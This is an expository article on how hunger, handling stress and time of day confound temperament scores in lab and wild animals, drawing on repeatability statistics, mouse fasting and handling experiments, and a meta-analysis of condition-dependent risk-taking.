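# Hunger, Stress and Time of Day as Confounds in Animal Temperament Scores

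## What a temperament score measures, and how a passing state enters it

In animal behaviour research, temperament means lasting differences in behaviour between individuals of one species. For example, some mice explore an unfamiliar room sooner than others, and do so again a month later. Many researchers call this animal personality. To measure it, they give an animal a short standard test, often five or ten minutes long, and turn its behaviour into a number called a temperament score. Behavioural ecologists use these scores to study how individual differences relate to survival and evolution, and drug researchers use scores from rats and mice as a stand-in for human anxiety.

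Animals arrive at the test in different conditions. One may be hungry, another may have just been through a stressful cage change, and a nocturnal animal may be near the end of its sleep. If such a condition changes the behaviour that the researcher counts, the score reflects both the animal's lasting disposition and its passing state, and the researcher can't separate the two from the score alone. Hunger, stress and the hour of testing are then confounds, meaning factors other than the disposition of interest that change the score and that a researcher can mistake for the disposition. People who score the behaviour of language models face a version of this problem, because a model's replies depend on the conversation so far.

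### The tests

Most of the standard tests give an animal a choice between exploring and staying safe. In the open-field test, a researcher places the animal in a bare, walled arena and watches it for at least five minutes. Gencturk and Unal (2024), in *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety*, date the test to the 1930s, when researchers counted droppings as a sign of timidity. Rodents tend to keep close to walls, so researchers now usually compare time at the centre with time at the edge, and interpret more time at the centre as less anxiety. Distance covered is another common measure. Drug researchers often use it to check general activity, whereas Sweep, Royauté and Dochtermann (2026), in *Genetic and environmental sources of behavioural individuality*, used it to score exploration in crickets. Each cricket sat under a cup for 30 seconds and then had 220 seconds to roam an arena 30 cm square.

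The elevated plus-maze is a raised cross with two walled arms and two open ones. Clément, Joubert and colleagues (2007), in *Anxiety in Mice*, built one with arms 27 cm long and 5 cm wide, 38.5 cm above the floor. They placed each mouse on the central platform facing an open arm and filmed it for five minutes. The main measure is time on the open arms, with more time taken to mean less anxiety. Mice that entered the open arms more often also entered the closed arms more often, which suggests that the number of entries mostly reflects how much a mouse moves rather than how anxious it is. The light-dark box creates the same conflict between exploring and staying sheltered, but without the height. In Clément and colleagues' version, a short tunnel joined a dark box to a box under a 100-watt bulb. The mouse started in the dark, and the observer recorded its time in the light and its crossings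 over five minutes.

Emergence tests are common with fish. In *Does inbreeding affect personality traits?*, the researchers put each male in a dark plastic box inside an unfamiliar aquarium, waited five minutes, removed the door and timed how long the fish took to come out. They scored fish that came out sooner as bolder and gave any fish that stayed inside the maximum time of 300 seconds. A cap like this can make the measure unusable when many fish reach it. In *Personality in juvenile Atlantic cod ecotypes and implications for fisheries management*, the fish were still in the shelter after five minutes in 95 of 158 trials, and the researchers dropped the timing from their analysis because it could not rank the fish that shared the maximum time.

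A novel-object test adds one unfamiliar object to otherwise unchanged surroundings, and researchers treat approaching it as boldness. In *Unexpected appetitive events promote positive affective state in juvenile European sea bass*, each fish had five minutes to settle in a small round tank before the experimenter placed a blue marble in the middle and filmed for 20 minutes. The test is awkward to repeat because the novelty wears off. In *Personality, predation and group size*, researchers tested each lionfish six times over 21 days, lowering a randomly selected toy figure into the tank each time.

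In a free-exploration test, the animal chooses whether to enter the unfamiliar place, whereas in the rodent tests described so far a person puts it there. Clément and colleagues housed each mouse for about 24 hours in one half of a box, with food, water and bedding, and then removed the partition. For ten minutes they recorded how far the mouse moved in each half, how long it spent in the new half, and how often it approached the new half and then backed away. *Assessing Affective State in Laboratory Rodents to Promote Animal Welfare* describes how other laboratories connect the home cage to an open arena by a tunnel.

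Whether an animal enters the test by choice affects what its score can mean. Schabacker and Knörnschild (2026), in *Chiroptera Personality*, a guide to testing bats, argue that a lot of movement after forced entry may be a sign of stress, while the same movement after voluntary entry more plausibly shows exploration. They advise researchers to report "latency to emerge from a shelter" and to use the word "boldness" only when other tests support it. This caution seems right, given that Burns (2008), in *The validity of three tests of temperament in guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, compared repeated open-field, emergence and novel-object tests and found that only the open-field test was a valid measure of boldness and exploration in that species. For rodents, Gencturk and Unal report that researchers still disagree about whether the plus-maze and similar tests measure anxiety, fear-driven escape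 or simple avoidance.

### Trait and state

A trait is a disposition that differs between individuals and lasts across the times and situations of interest. A state is a condition that changes over minutes, hours or days and alters an individual's behaviour. Anxiety can be either. Roelofs, Boleij and colleagues (2016), in *Making Decisions under Ambiguity*, describe trait anxiety as an animal's own basal level and state anxiety as what the animal experiences at a particular moment. An animal with high trait anxiety reacts to threats more often and more strongly, so its state during a test depends on both the trait and the situation.

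Some researchers have tried to classify whole tests as measuring either state or trait anxiety. Clément and colleagues follow a convention that the plus-maze and light-dark box measure state anxiety, because they force the animal into an alarming place, while free exploration, in which the animal chooses whether to enter, measures trait anxiety. They looked for support in a principal component analysis, which groups measures that rise and fall together across animals. Among 81 mice, the two light-dark measures formed one component and the free-exploration measures formed the other three. The tests therefore measure different things, but the mice took each test only once, so the results cannot show which of the differences lasts. Circumstances can also affect a score when entry is voluntary. In *Lockbox enrichment facilitates manipulative and cognitive activities for mice*, mice with puzzle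 boxes to open showed less trait-type anxiety in free exploration than a comparison group did.

It is better to separate traits from passing states by how long they last relative to the study. Suppose a rat has an infection that lasts ten days. If a researcher tests the rat on Monday and again on Wednesday, the infection affects both scores and looks like part of the rat's character. If the second test comes three months later, the infection counts as a passing state. Sweep and colleagues define differences between individuals to include any environmental influence whose effects last at least as long as the measurement period, and they note that this can include otherwise temporary states. Schabacker and Knörnschild therefore recommend long gaps between tests, but not so long that the trait itself may change.

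*Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations*, a paper on human personality, similarly treats a state as having the same content as the corresponding trait but applying over a shorter time. It also reports that stable differences between people account for only 18 to 33 per cent of the variance in momentary measures of the "Big Five" personality traits.

### The measurement model

A simple equation keeps these ingredients apart:

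score = population mean + individual's trait + effect of current state + error

The trait term is how far the individual's disposition moves its score above or below the population mean, and it is the same at every test. The state term can change from one test to the next. Error covers what remains, such as a tracking mistake or a chance turn to the left. Suppose the mean time on the open arms of a plus-maze is 20 seconds. A mouse with a trait value of +4, a state effect of +3 and an error of −1 scores 26, and so does one with an average trait, a state effect of +5 and an error of +1. From one test, the researcher cannot tell that their traits differ. *A theory of states and traits*, a revised theory from human psychology, starts from the same difficulty, that observations are fallible and always made in some situation.

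Repeated tests allow a partial separation. Among-individual variance is the spread of individuals' average scores around the population average. Within-individual variance is the spread of one individual's scores around its own average. Repeatability, also known as the intraclass correlation, is the share of the total that lies among individuals:

repeatability = among-individual variance ÷ (among-individual variance + within-individual variance)

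Repeatability runs from 0 to 1. It also equals the correlation between scores from the same individual (Wilson 2018, *How should we interpret estimates of individual repeatability?*). With a repeatability of 0.4, an animal that scores 5 points above average on one test should score about 2 points above average on the next.

Sweep and colleagues tested 238 crickets up to three times each, some from a genetically varied population and some from lines so inbred that their members were almost identical. In the varied population, the among-individual variance in distance travelled was 2.3 and the within-individual variance was 3.4 (in units of 10,000 square centimetres), giving a repeatability of 0.41. In the inbred crickets, the variances were 0.81 and 4.6, and repeatability was only 0.15. It was lower both because the inbred crickets differed less from one another and because individuals varied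 more from test to test.

The average repeatability of behaviour in general is near the upper of those two values. Bell et al (2009) pooled published estimates in a meta-analysis, and later authors quote the average as 0.37 or round it to 0.4. This figure is a share of variance. People in the field sometimes wrongly describe it as a 40 per cent chance that a single observation shows the animal's true character.

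Because repeatability is a ratio, the same value can come from large differences among animals or from small differences combined with very steady individuals. Researchers disagree about how to interpret it. When Sánchez-Tójar, Moiron and Niemelä surveyed 430 researchers for *Ambiguous terminology in animal personality research*, about 43 per cent took repeatability to describe differences in average behaviour among individuals, 17 per cent took it to describe how flexible individuals are, and 22 per cent chose both. They also reviewed 88 articles, of which only 27 reported the two variances behind the ratio.

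### Four ways a state does harm

A state can change repeatability even when the trait stays the same. Suppose that trait differences contribute a variance of 4 to a population's scores, state differences contribute 3, and error contributes 3. Assume also that trait and state are unrelated, so the variances add up to 10.

If a researcher tests all the animals when they are equally hungry, and hunger adds 2 points to each score, the order of the animals does not change. Hunger no longer contributes any variance, and repeatability is 4 ÷ 7, or 0.57. But the shift biases comparisons between groups. A colony tested hungry will look 2 points bolder than an identical colony tested after a meal, and a careless reader will attribute the difference to breeding.

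When the test itself becomes more alarming, scores shift by nearly the same amount across animals. Varga, Pejtsik and colleagues (2025), in *Repeated behavioral testing and the use of summary measures reveal trait anxiety*, tested rats and mice three times in the plus-maze, open field and light-dark box, and then a fourth time under more aversive lighting. Male rats spent less time in the exposed parts of the plus-maze and the open field in the fourth round than in the third, by 0.3 and 0.4 standard deviations. The animals still largely kept their positions relative to one another. Scores combined across all the ordinary tests correlated with scores under the harsher light at up to 0.78, while single tests predicted less well. Even the highest correlation was well short of 1, so the shift was not perfectly equal.

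More often a state varies at random from one test to the next. A mouse may be hungry on Tuesday and full on Friday, while its neighbours follow other patterns. Averages across many animals are still roughly correct, but the changing states add noise to each individual's score. In the invented population, all the state variance now falls within individuals, and repeatability is 4 ÷ 10, or 0.4. A weak correlation between temperament and, say, survival may then reflect poor measurement of temperament, and a study can miss a real effect.

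Varga and colleagues saw this kind of loss when they compared rats reared alone with rats reared in groups. No single session of the plus-maze showed a reliable difference between the two, but the average of two sessions did. The result fits the idea that a single session mostly catches passing states, but does not prove it. Averaging also reduces ordinary measurement error, and the comparison does not show how much of the noise came from each source.

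A state that differs steadily between animals instead makes the measurement look better than it is. Suppose each animal in the invented population has its own level of hunger, perhaps because dominant cage-mates always eat first, and the researcher always tests it at that level. Hunger then affects each animal's score equally at every test, as a trait would. Repeatability rises from 0.4 to (4 + 3) ÷ 10, or 0.7, although the trait variance is still 4. A researcher who saw only this rise might conclude that the test had improved, when nearly half of the apparent consistency came from the feeding order. Such consistency is usually called pseudo-repeatability.

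Real states often lie between these cases. An animal low in the feeding order is hungrier than the others on average, but its hunger still rises and falls. Wilson points out that one factor can contribute to variance both among and within individuals, so it can raise or lower repeatability. If half of the state variance in the example carries over from test to test, repeatability is 0.55.

| State of the animals at testing | Variance that repeats | Total variance | Repeatability |
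|---|---|---|---|
| Independent from test to test | 4 | 10 | 0.40 |
| Half of the state variance carries over | 5.5 | 10 | 0.55 |
| The same state for every animal | 4 | 7 | 0.57 |
| Each animal always in its own state | 7 | 10 | 0.70 |

The two middle rows have almost equal repeatabilities, although one comes from a well-controlled study and the other from a study with a confound. Repeatability alone may therefore not reveal a confound.

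Wilson objects to calling the 0.7 biased, because it correctly describes the data that went into it. He gives the example of a population spread across rich and poor patches of habitat, where animals rarely move between patches. Differences in food supply are then a real and lasting part of how those animals differ. Removing them statistically gives a different repeatability, the one to expect if all the animals lived in the same surroundings. On this view, researchers have to say which of the two repeatabilities they want to measure. The argument is statistically sound, but it doesn't justify calling the larger number a measure of disposition, because the 0.7 would fall if the dominant cage-mates were taken away.

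The last kind of harm comes from a state that affects some animals more than others, so the model's state effect must depend on the individual as well as on its condition. In an invented example, two fed mice score 10 and 9. Hunger adds 2 points to the first mouse's score and 6 to the second's, so when both are hungry they score 12 and 15 and their order reverses. Testing every animal in the same state corrects for a shift that is equal across animals, but not for an unequal one like this. A laboratory that tests only hungry mice gets a ranking that holds for hungry mice, and a second laboratory that tests fed mice can find the reverse without either having made a mistake. The gap between the two scores also changes, from 1 point to 3. Wilson makes the general point that when individuals differ in how they respond to a condition, the among-individual variance depends on that condition. A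 repeatability estimated from fed animals therefore need not hold for hungry ones, even if the researcher measured both groups perfectly.

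## Hunger: when food deprivation makes an animal look bolder

The hungry mice in these invented examples always scored higher than the fed ones, and real hungry mice often do too. After a day without food, a mouse tends to spend more time in the exposed parts of a test arena, which researchers usually interpret as a sign that it has become bolder or less anxious. Biologists explain the change simply by the animal's need to go and look for food. But the effect depends on how long the animal has gone without food and on what the researcher measures, and it is much less consistent in other species.

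### How hunger changes a mouse's score

Much of the effect in mice depends on AgRP neurons, cells in the hypothalamus, a brain region that helps control eating. They are named after agouti-related peptide, a signalling molecule they release. These neurons fire faster as a mouse's need for food grows and slow down within minutes of the start of a meal.

Li, Hou and colleagues (2019), in *AGRP neurons modulate fasting-induced anxiolytic effects*, tested whether the length of a fast matters. They put three groups of 14 male mice in a brightly lit open field for ten minutes each, all in the morning. One group had food throughout, one had fasted since nine the previous evening (12 hours), and one had fasted since nine the previous morning (24 hours). The 24-hour group spent more time in the centre than the fed mice (p = 0.03) and the 12-hour group (p = 0.01). The 12-hour group did not differ significantly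 from the fed mice (p = 0.94).

The mice fasted for 12 hours were hungry. Mice eat about 70 per cent of their food at night, so they had missed most of a day's intake, and when food came back they ate far more in two hours than fed mice did. Yet they did not spend more time in the centre, although groups of 14 could have missed a small effect. A researcher therefore can't use appetite to tell whether a fast has shifted the scores. A long fast also lowers blood glucose and raises corticosterone, a stress hormone, as well as increasing appetite, so comparing fasted and fed mice cannot show which of these changes moved the score.

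In the elevated plus-maze, mice on a 24-hour fast spent more time on the open arms than fed mice but did not travel further in total. The unchanged distance is evidence against simple restlessness, which would also make mice wander onto the open arms more.

To test whether AgRP neurons cause the change, Li and colleagues switched them on and off. They injected a virus that made only these neurons produce an artificial receptor. A drug then excited or silenced the neurons, depending on the version of the receptor. Control mice received the same drug, but their virus carried only a fluorescent marker. Each mouse went into the plus-maze half an hour after receiving the drug.

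Exciting these neurons made fed mice spend more time on the open arms than fed controls. Silencing them in fed mice made no difference, probably because they are already quiet in a fed mouse in the morning. In mice fasted for 24 hours, silencing them reduced the time on the open arms. The neurons can therefore raise the score without a fast, and they contribute to the rise during one. The last comparison was between two fasted groups, so it does not show whether silencing removed all or only part of the effect of fasting. Li and colleagues accept that other brain regions may be involved.

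Dodt, Widdershooven and colleagues (2024), in *NPY-mediated synaptic plasticity in the extended amygdala prioritizes feeding during starvation*, studied the fibres that AgRP neurons send to the bed nucleus of the stria terminalis, a region involved in anxiety. This region also receives fear-related signals from the central amygdala. In slices of mouse brain, an overnight fast raised the share of sampled bed nucleus cells that responded to AgRP neurons from about 4.5 to 12 per cent, and cut the average strength of the signals from the amygdala by more than 40 per cent. Neither change occurred in mice that lacked neuropeptide Y, another molecule that AgRP neurons release.

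The behaviour followed the same pattern. Dodt and colleagues used an elevated O-maze, a ring-shaped version of the plus-maze, with food pellets on the open sections. Fourteen normal mice spent more time in the open sections when fasted, but seven mice without neuropeptide Y did not. In their home cages after a fast, both kinds of mouse ate about the same amount in the first 20 minutes, so the mice without neuropeptide Y seem to have been hungry but no more willing to enter the open sections. The normal mice may have spent some of their extra time there fetching and eating the food. Li and colleagues found their effect without food in the maze, so eating cannot be the whole explanation.

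Hunger also varies among mice that always have food. Li and colleagues tested fed mice soon after the lights came on or in the two hours before they went off, with 12 males and 12 females at each time. Both sexes spent more time on the open arms late in the light period, when mice have eaten little for hours and AgRP neurons fire faster. An open-field comparison with five mice per group gave the same result. Hunger is a plausible cause, but the researchers did not record when each mouse had last eaten, and corticosterone, glucose and insulin also follow a daily rhythm.

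### Which measures pick it up

Within a single test, hunger can change some measures but not others. In *Hunger modulates exploration through suppression of dopamine signaling*, Kamath, Lodder and colleagues (2025) restricted food until their hungry mice weighed 80 to 90 per cent of their normal weight. Each mouse spent about 25 minutes a day for two days in an empty arena, 60 cm square. On the third day, the arena contained a toy building brick near one corner.

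The nine hungry mice spent longer near the brick than the eight fed mice (p = 0.008), but they did not approach it significantly more often (p = 0.31). They also behaved less cautiously near it. A wary mouse stretches towards an unfamiliar object nose first and keeps its tail behind it, but the hungry mice spent a larger share of their time with the tail exposed to the brick. The hungry mice would therefore have scored as bolder on time spent near the brick, but not clearly so on number of approaches. With only 17 mice, the study could have missed a modest effect on approaches, but hunger plainly affected them less than it affected time near the brick.

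Dodt and colleagues found that fasted mice looked bolder in one respect, spending more time in the open sections of the O-maze. But they also waited longer before first leaving the closed sections, and would therefore look more timid by latency, the measure that emergence tests rely on. Dodt and colleagues suggest that the fasted mice were slower to start to save energy.

Kamath and colleagues traced the longer visits to dopamine, a signalling molecule best known for its role in reward. In the tail of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, dopamine seems to track possible threats, and it rises when a mouse backs away from an unfamiliar object. The researchers measured it with a fluorescent sensor in ten hungry and eight fed mice. Averaged over all encounters with the brick, dopamine rose less in the hungry mice. The response was similar in both groups for the first several encounters,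 then faded faster in the hungry mice.

Kamath and colleagues think that mice learn about possible threats from a dopamine signal in this region, and that hunger weakens the signal. If they are right, the effect of hunger on the score builds up during the session, so a test that records only the first approach would show less of it than one that adds up time over 25 minutes.

To check that dopamine affects the behaviour, they used light to trigger its release in the tail of the striatum whenever a hungry mouse came close to the brick. They set the strength of the light so that the release matched the response to an electric shock to the foot, a strong threat. The nine stimulated mice spent less time near the brick than nine hungry controls. Both groups ate about the same amount in a feeding test straight afterwards, so the stimulation made the mice more cautious without reducing their appetite.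 Li and colleagues also saw appetite and caution vary separately after a 12-hour fast, when appetite was high but time in the centre was normal.

Exciting AgRP neurons in fed mice largely reproduced the effects of hunger. The mice stayed longer near the brick, exposed their tails more and released less dopamine on retreat, but did not approach more often. Silencing the neurons in hungry mice had the opposite effects and also reduced the number of approaches, so researchers cannot treat that number as independent of hunger.

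The silencing experiment also shows how hard it is to study one state without disturbing another. The mice received the drug by injection shortly before the test, and dopamine still rose in the hungry controls when they retreated from the brick. Kamath and colleagues suggest that stress from the injection may have caused the rise, even though the mice had received daily practice injections of saline.

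In a further test, the difference between hungry and fed mice depended on whether there was a threat. Mice learned to leave a shelter and cross an arena for drops of liquid food. The researchers then added a mock predator that charged noisily whenever a mouse crossed a line. Before the predator appeared, hungry and fed mice spent about the same time in the arena on each trip. Afterwards, the fed mice almost stopped collecting food and cut their trips short, while the hungry ones kept going. Measuring only trip length in the calm sessions would have missed the effect of hunger.

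### Do hungry animals in general take more risks?

These experiments explain how hunger can raise a mouse's score, but not whether other animals should react the same way. Evolutionary theory makes two opposing predictions. Under asset protection, a well-fed animal is cautious because it has more to lose, since it can expect to survive and breed if it stays safe. Under state-dependent safety, a well-fed animal takes more risks because it is stronger or faster and so more likely to escape.

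A simple calculation shows how both can be right. Suppose that a fish can expect V future offspring if it stays hidden. A feeding trip would add g offspring, but carries a probability p of death. The trip is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × (V + g) > V

Suppose that leaving cover to feed adds 1 expected offspring but carries a 0.1 risk of death. A well-fed fish with 20 expected offspring would have 0.9 × 21 = 18.9 if it left, so it should stay hidden. A hungry fish with 5 expected offspring would have 0.9 × 6 = 5.4, so it should leave. This tendency for animals with more to lose to take fewer risks is called asset protection. But if the well-fed fish is better at escaping, with a risk of 0.02 against 0.2 for the hungry one, the predictions reverse. The well-fed fish would have 0.98 × 21 = 20.6 and should leave, while the hungry fish would have 0.8 × 6 = 4.8 and should stay, so hunger would make the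 fish look more timid. A researcher therefore cannot tell from theory alone in which direction to correct a score.

Moran, Sánchez-Tójar and colleagues, in *Poor nutritional condition promotes high-risk behaviours*, looked for the average direction in published experiments. Their meta-analysis covered 126 studies and 1,297 comparisons. In each study, researchers had given separate groups of animals better or worse diets and then measured their reactions to predators, unfamiliar objects or unfamiliar places. Moran and colleagues expressed each comparison as a log response ratio:

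lnRR = ln(mean risk-taking in poor condition ÷ mean risk-taking in good condition)

A value of zero means no difference. The average was 0.23, which means that animals in poor condition took 26 per cent more risk, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 15 to 38 per cent. Accounting for how closely the species are related left the average unchanged but widened the interval to roughly 9 to 46 per cent.

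| Comparisons included | lnRR (95% interval) | Approximate difference in poor condition |
|---|---|---|
| All, allowing for relatedness | 0.23 (0.09 to 0.38) | +26% |
| Feeding under threat of predation | 0.75 (0.53 to 0.97) | +112% |
| Feeding in an unfamiliar place | 0.36 (0.20 to 0.52) | +43% |
| Leaving the shoal in an unfamiliar place | 0.37 (0.06 to 0.67) | +45% |
| Animals reared in the wild | 0.32 (0.16 to 0.48) | +38% |
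| Animals reared in a laboratory | 0.13 (−0.03 to 0.30) | +14% |
| Studies whose results came only from the authors on request | 0.10 (−0.16 to 0.35) | +11% |

Moran and colleagues preregistered their predictions. They expected no clear overall effect and more caution towards predators from animals in poor condition, as state-dependent safety implies. Instead, the average effect was positive in every kind of test, which on the whole favours asset protection or a simple need to avoid starvation.

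However, 26 per cent is probably too high for temperament scores measured in an empty arena. By far the largest effect comes from tests that measured feeding near a predator, where a hungry animal has reason to eat more whether or not it is bolder. Published results also seem to be skewed towards positive findings. For results that Moran and colleagues could get only by writing to the researchers, the effect was less than half the overall average and compatible with zero. Their average excludes domesticated animals and laboratory breeds, including the standard laboratory mouse. The mouse experiments are therefore separate evidence, and they agree with the meta-analysis on the direction of the effect.

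The average effect of hunger on emergence from a refuge, one of the most common measures of boldness, was close to zero and very uncertain. This can mean that hunger has no effect, or that it has opposite effects in different studies. Näslund and Wright (2021), in *Unreplicable state‐dependent effects on start‐box emergence latency in wild‐origin sticklebacks*, saw opposite effects in a single laboratory. They kept some three-spined and nine-spined sticklebacks on a high ration throughout, and restricted the food of others before feeding them up again. Then they timed how long each fish took to leave a start box.

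In 2012, fish on a steady high ration took longer to emerge than fish that had been short of food and then recovered, as asset protection predicts. The researchers tried to replicate the experiment exactly in 2013 and found the reverse, as state-dependent safety predicts. Fish also emerged sooner overall in the second year. Either experiment alone would have appeared to support one of the two theories.

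Näslund and Wright suggest that the wild-caught fish may have differed between the years in population or experience, or that the test is sensitive to small, unnoticed changes in procedure. Either way, a difference in emergence time between two groups with different feeding histories is weak evidence about hunger until someone replicates it.

These sticklebacks were well fed by the time of the test, so the experiment tested the effects of an earlier shortage more than those of current hunger. In *State-dependent behavior and alternative behavioral strategies in brown trout*, Näslund and Johnsson (2016) deliberately separated the two. They gave young trout high or low rations for 12 days, then high or low rations for another 23, which made four groups of 21 to 23 fish. The day before each test, they fed every fish until it was full, to even out acute hunger.

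Fish that had gone from a high to a low ration were 15 to 21 per cent more active in an open field than the other groups, but individuals varied so much that the statistical support was weak. The fish on low rations throughout did not stand out, even though they had received only a quarter as much food as the best-fed group. If the effect simply grew with the shortage, it would have been clearest in them. The result is also relevant to the common precaution of feeding animals before a test, as the researchers did with male guppies in *Personality, sperm traits and a test for their combined dependence*, because a meal removes appetite without restoring depleted reserves.

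Longer deprivation does not guarantee a clearer effect. In *Food deprivation reduces social interest in the European sea bass Dicentrarchus labrax*, Aimon, Le Bayon and colleagues compared 23 young sea bass deprived of food for three weeks with 30 fed daily. The deprived fish had lost weight, while the others had grown. Over four days, the researchers tested each fish in a bare arena, then with an opaque jar, then with another fish hidden inside the same jar, and finally with a shelter.

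The researchers combined the measurements into scores for risk-taking, exploratory activity and solitariness. Deprived and fed fish did not differ in risk-taking or exploration, but the deprived fish showed less interest in the hidden companion. With groups of this size, the study could have missed a modest difference. Three weeks without food may also be less urgent for a sea bass, which can go months without eating in the wild, than one day is for a mouse. If so, hours of fasting are not comparable across species, and a fasting rule that works for mice is of little use in fish research.

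### Does hunger change which animal looks boldest?

Hunger preserves the animals' ranking only if it shifts all their scores by about the same amount. Most of the evidence so far comes from separate groups of hungry and fed animals, so it cannot show whether this happens. Li and colleagues did not measure how much individual mice changed between a fed day and a fasted day, and neither did Kamath and colleagues in their comparison of hungry and fed mice.

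Moran and colleagues also compared the spread of scores in the two conditions. Relative to the mean, scores were about 3 per cent less variable among animals in poor condition, but the interval ran from 8 per cent less to 3 per cent more, so there was no clear difference. This is only weak evidence that animals keep the same rank order in both conditions, because two animals can swap places without changing the spread of the group. Testing rank order would take repeated measurements of each animal, and Moran and colleagues point out that few published studies report them.

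Animals may not all respond equally. When Kamath and colleagues excited AgRP neurons in fed mice, the mice whose eating increased most also tended to increase their exploration of the brick the most. Part of this variation must come from the method, since the virus reaches more neurons in some mice than in others. Still, two mice can receive the same treatment and shift by different amounts.

In the sea bass, fed fish that took more risks interacted more with the hidden companion, whereas deprived fish that took more risks were more solitary. Average risk-taking did not change, but three weeks of feeding history reversed the kind of correlation that researchers often treat as part of the structure of a species' temperament.

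In 2021, its journal retracted *Prolonged food restriction decreases body condition and reduces repeatability in personality traits*, a 2016 study of three spider species by Lichtenstein, DiRienzo and colleagues. The study had reported that long food restriction sharply reduced among-individual variance in boldness and aggressiveness, and with it repeatability, in two of the species. According to the retraction note, three authors requested the retraction after finding anomalies in the raw data that made the conclusions unreliable, while another author, Jonathan Pruitt, disagreed. The study therefore supports no conclusion in either direction, even when an older review cites it.

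The best remaining evidence comes from fish that could eat during some of their trials. In *Suppression of personality variation in boldness during foraging in three-spined sticklebacks*, MacGregor, Cottage and Ioannou (2021) tested 64 fish once a day for four days. Each 40-minute trial began with the fish in a refuge. On two of the days, a dish at the far end of the channel held 50 bloodworms, and on the other two there was no food. The researchers recorded how long each fish took to emerge and how long it spent near the refuge in the first and last five minutes.

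They then tested whether the fish kept the same order from one trial to the next, using a rank correlation, which is 1 if the order is identical and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. In the trials with food, the order became less consistent, with the correlation for time near the refuge falling from 0.73 in the first five minutes to 0.43 in the last five, a larger drop than chance would easily produce (p = 0.028). In the trials without food, it was 0.24 at the start and 0.33 at the end, with no reliable change.

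The paper's title calls this suppression, which describes only half of the pattern, because even after the fall the correlation of 0.43 was higher than either value from the trials without food. The prospect of a meal seems to have first made the differences between fish more consistent, and the meal then made them less so. Emergence time did not show this pattern. Its correlation was 0.53 without food and 0.62 with food, a difference well within chance. A researcher who scored only emergence would have concluded that the opportunity to feed did not affect the ranking.

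MacGregor and colleagues expected the bold fish to eat early, fill up and retreat to the refuge. The results partly fit this prediction. Fish that emerged quickly in the trials without food were more likely than shy fish to feed in the first five minutes of a feeding trial, but not in the last five. They also changed their use of the refuge more than shy fish did, but some spent more time near it by the end and others spent less.

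The researchers suggest that some fish were already full while others were still learning that the dish held food. They did not measure fullness directly, and the amount eaten ranged from nothing in 23 of the 126 feeding trials to all 50 worms in four. Whatever the cause, subtracting the same amount from every fish's score to correct for the meal would not have restored the original order.

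## Handling and recent stress: when the route to the test changes the result

In most standard tests, a person takes the mouse from its cage, carries it to the arena and puts it down moments before recording starts. Being caught may frighten the mouse more than the arena does. Handling then causes part of the fear measured in the test, and a mouse can get a low score for exploration because it was caught half a minute earlier.

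Many laboratories try to control for handling stress by handling every animal in the same way. This keeps comparisons within a study fair if all the animals react equally, but if the handling frightens them all, it can hide the differences that the researcher wants to measure. Most of the evidence comes from comparing ways of picking up mice.

### Three ways to lift a mouse

Handlers usually pick up a laboratory mouse by the base of its tail. Hurst and West (2010), in *Taming anxiety in laboratory mice*, compared this method with two others. In tunnel handling, the mouse walks into a clear plastic tube, and the handler lifts the tube without touching the mouse. In cup handling, the handler scoops the mouse up and lets it walk over open, gloved hands. Mice from three common strains each experienced one of the three methods for a total of one minute a day over nine days.

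Before and after some sessions, the handler rested a gloved hand in the cage for a minute, holding the tunnel if the mice were used to it. By the ninth session, tunnel-handled mice of all three strains spent much longer investigating the hand or tunnel than tail-handled mice, which approached only briefly. In the plus-maze, tail-handled mice more often stretched forward into an open arm and then drew back, which researchers interpret as wariness. The effect on the number of open-arm entries was less consistent. When Hurst and West averaged the two mice in each cage, handling affected entries in two strains but not in the third, BALB/c (p = 0.76).

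Being caught by the tail seems to frighten mice, rather than any contact with it. Mice did not avoid a handler who first picked them up in a tunnel or cupped hands and only then held their tails to inspect their bellies.

A tube offers shelter, so mice in the approach test may be drawn to a hand holding one whatever their experience of handling, as Meyer, Gottschalk and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lack of evidence for a consistent differential impact of tail and tunnel*. Henderson, Dani and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Benefits of tunnel handling persist after repeated restraint, injection and anaesthesia* by offering both groups an empty gloved hand. The groups did not differ after one session (p = 0.88), but after five daily sessions the tunnel-handled mice spent more time with the hand. The appeal of the tube may therefore explain the first-day difference found in earlier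 studies, but not the one that develops later.

The way a mouse is picked up affects how it behaves, even when the lift is very short. Gouveia and Hurst (2019), in *Improving the practicality of using non-aversive handling methods to reduce background stress*, held mice for 2 to 60 seconds a day over five days. The handling method had a large effect on how much the mice approached the handler, but the length of the hold made no significant difference.

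Two days later, the experimenters placed each mouse in the centre of an open field. Compared with tail-handled mice, tunnel-handled mice spent more time in the centre but did not enter it significantly more often, while cupped mice entered it more often but did not spend more time there. The tunnel-handled mice were also slower to leave the centre after release, so part of their extra time there may come from that delay rather than from bold returns.

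### A test of smell that handling nearly ruined

Handling can affect test results even when a researcher isn't trying to measure anxiety. *Optimising reliability of mouse performance in behavioural testing* (Gouveia and Hurst, 2017) studied 48 female BALB/c mice, a fairly anxious strain, with 16 each assigned to handling by the tail, by tunnel or by cupped hands. Before the test, the mice had experienced their assigned method only at five fortnightly cage changes, for about two seconds each time. Four mice dropped out, leaving 16 in the tail group, 15 in the tunnel group and 13 in the cupped-hands group.

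The test measured whether a mouse could tell the urine of two males apart, which female mice normally do easily. The handler moved the mouse into an unfamiliar 70 by 60 cm arena the way it was usually handled. In the first three trials, each five minutes long, the arena contained urine from the same male, and the mouse should have lost interest as the smell became familiar. The fourth trial used urine from a different male, so a mouse that noticed the change should have sniffed more.

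All 15 tunnel-handled mice sniffed longer in the fourth trial than in the third. In each trial, most tail-handled mice did not sniff the urine at all, and as a group they showed no reliable response to the change. Someone who saw only these results could have concluded that the tail-handled mice had a poor sense of smell.

The researchers also averaged four kinds of behaviour over the trials and ran a principal component analysis on the averages. One component, exploration, accounted for 75 per cent of the variance. Exploration scores rose with movement, visits to the urine and time spent sniffing, and fell with wary stretching. Mice handled by tunnel or cupped hands had much higher scores than tail-handled mice (p < 0.0001). Handling also affected the response to the new scent (p = 0.003), but this effect was no longer detectable once the statistical model included the exploration score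 (p = 0.46).

Gouveia and Hurst conclude that tail handling impaired performance by suppressing exploration. This is plausible, but their model supports it less firmly than it appears to. Sniffing time is part of the exploration component, and the response to the new scent is the difference between two sniffing times. A mouse that never sniffs therefore gets a low exploration score and shows no response to the new scent simply because of how the scores are calculated. The handlers also knew which group each mouse belonged to, because they had to use that group's handling method.

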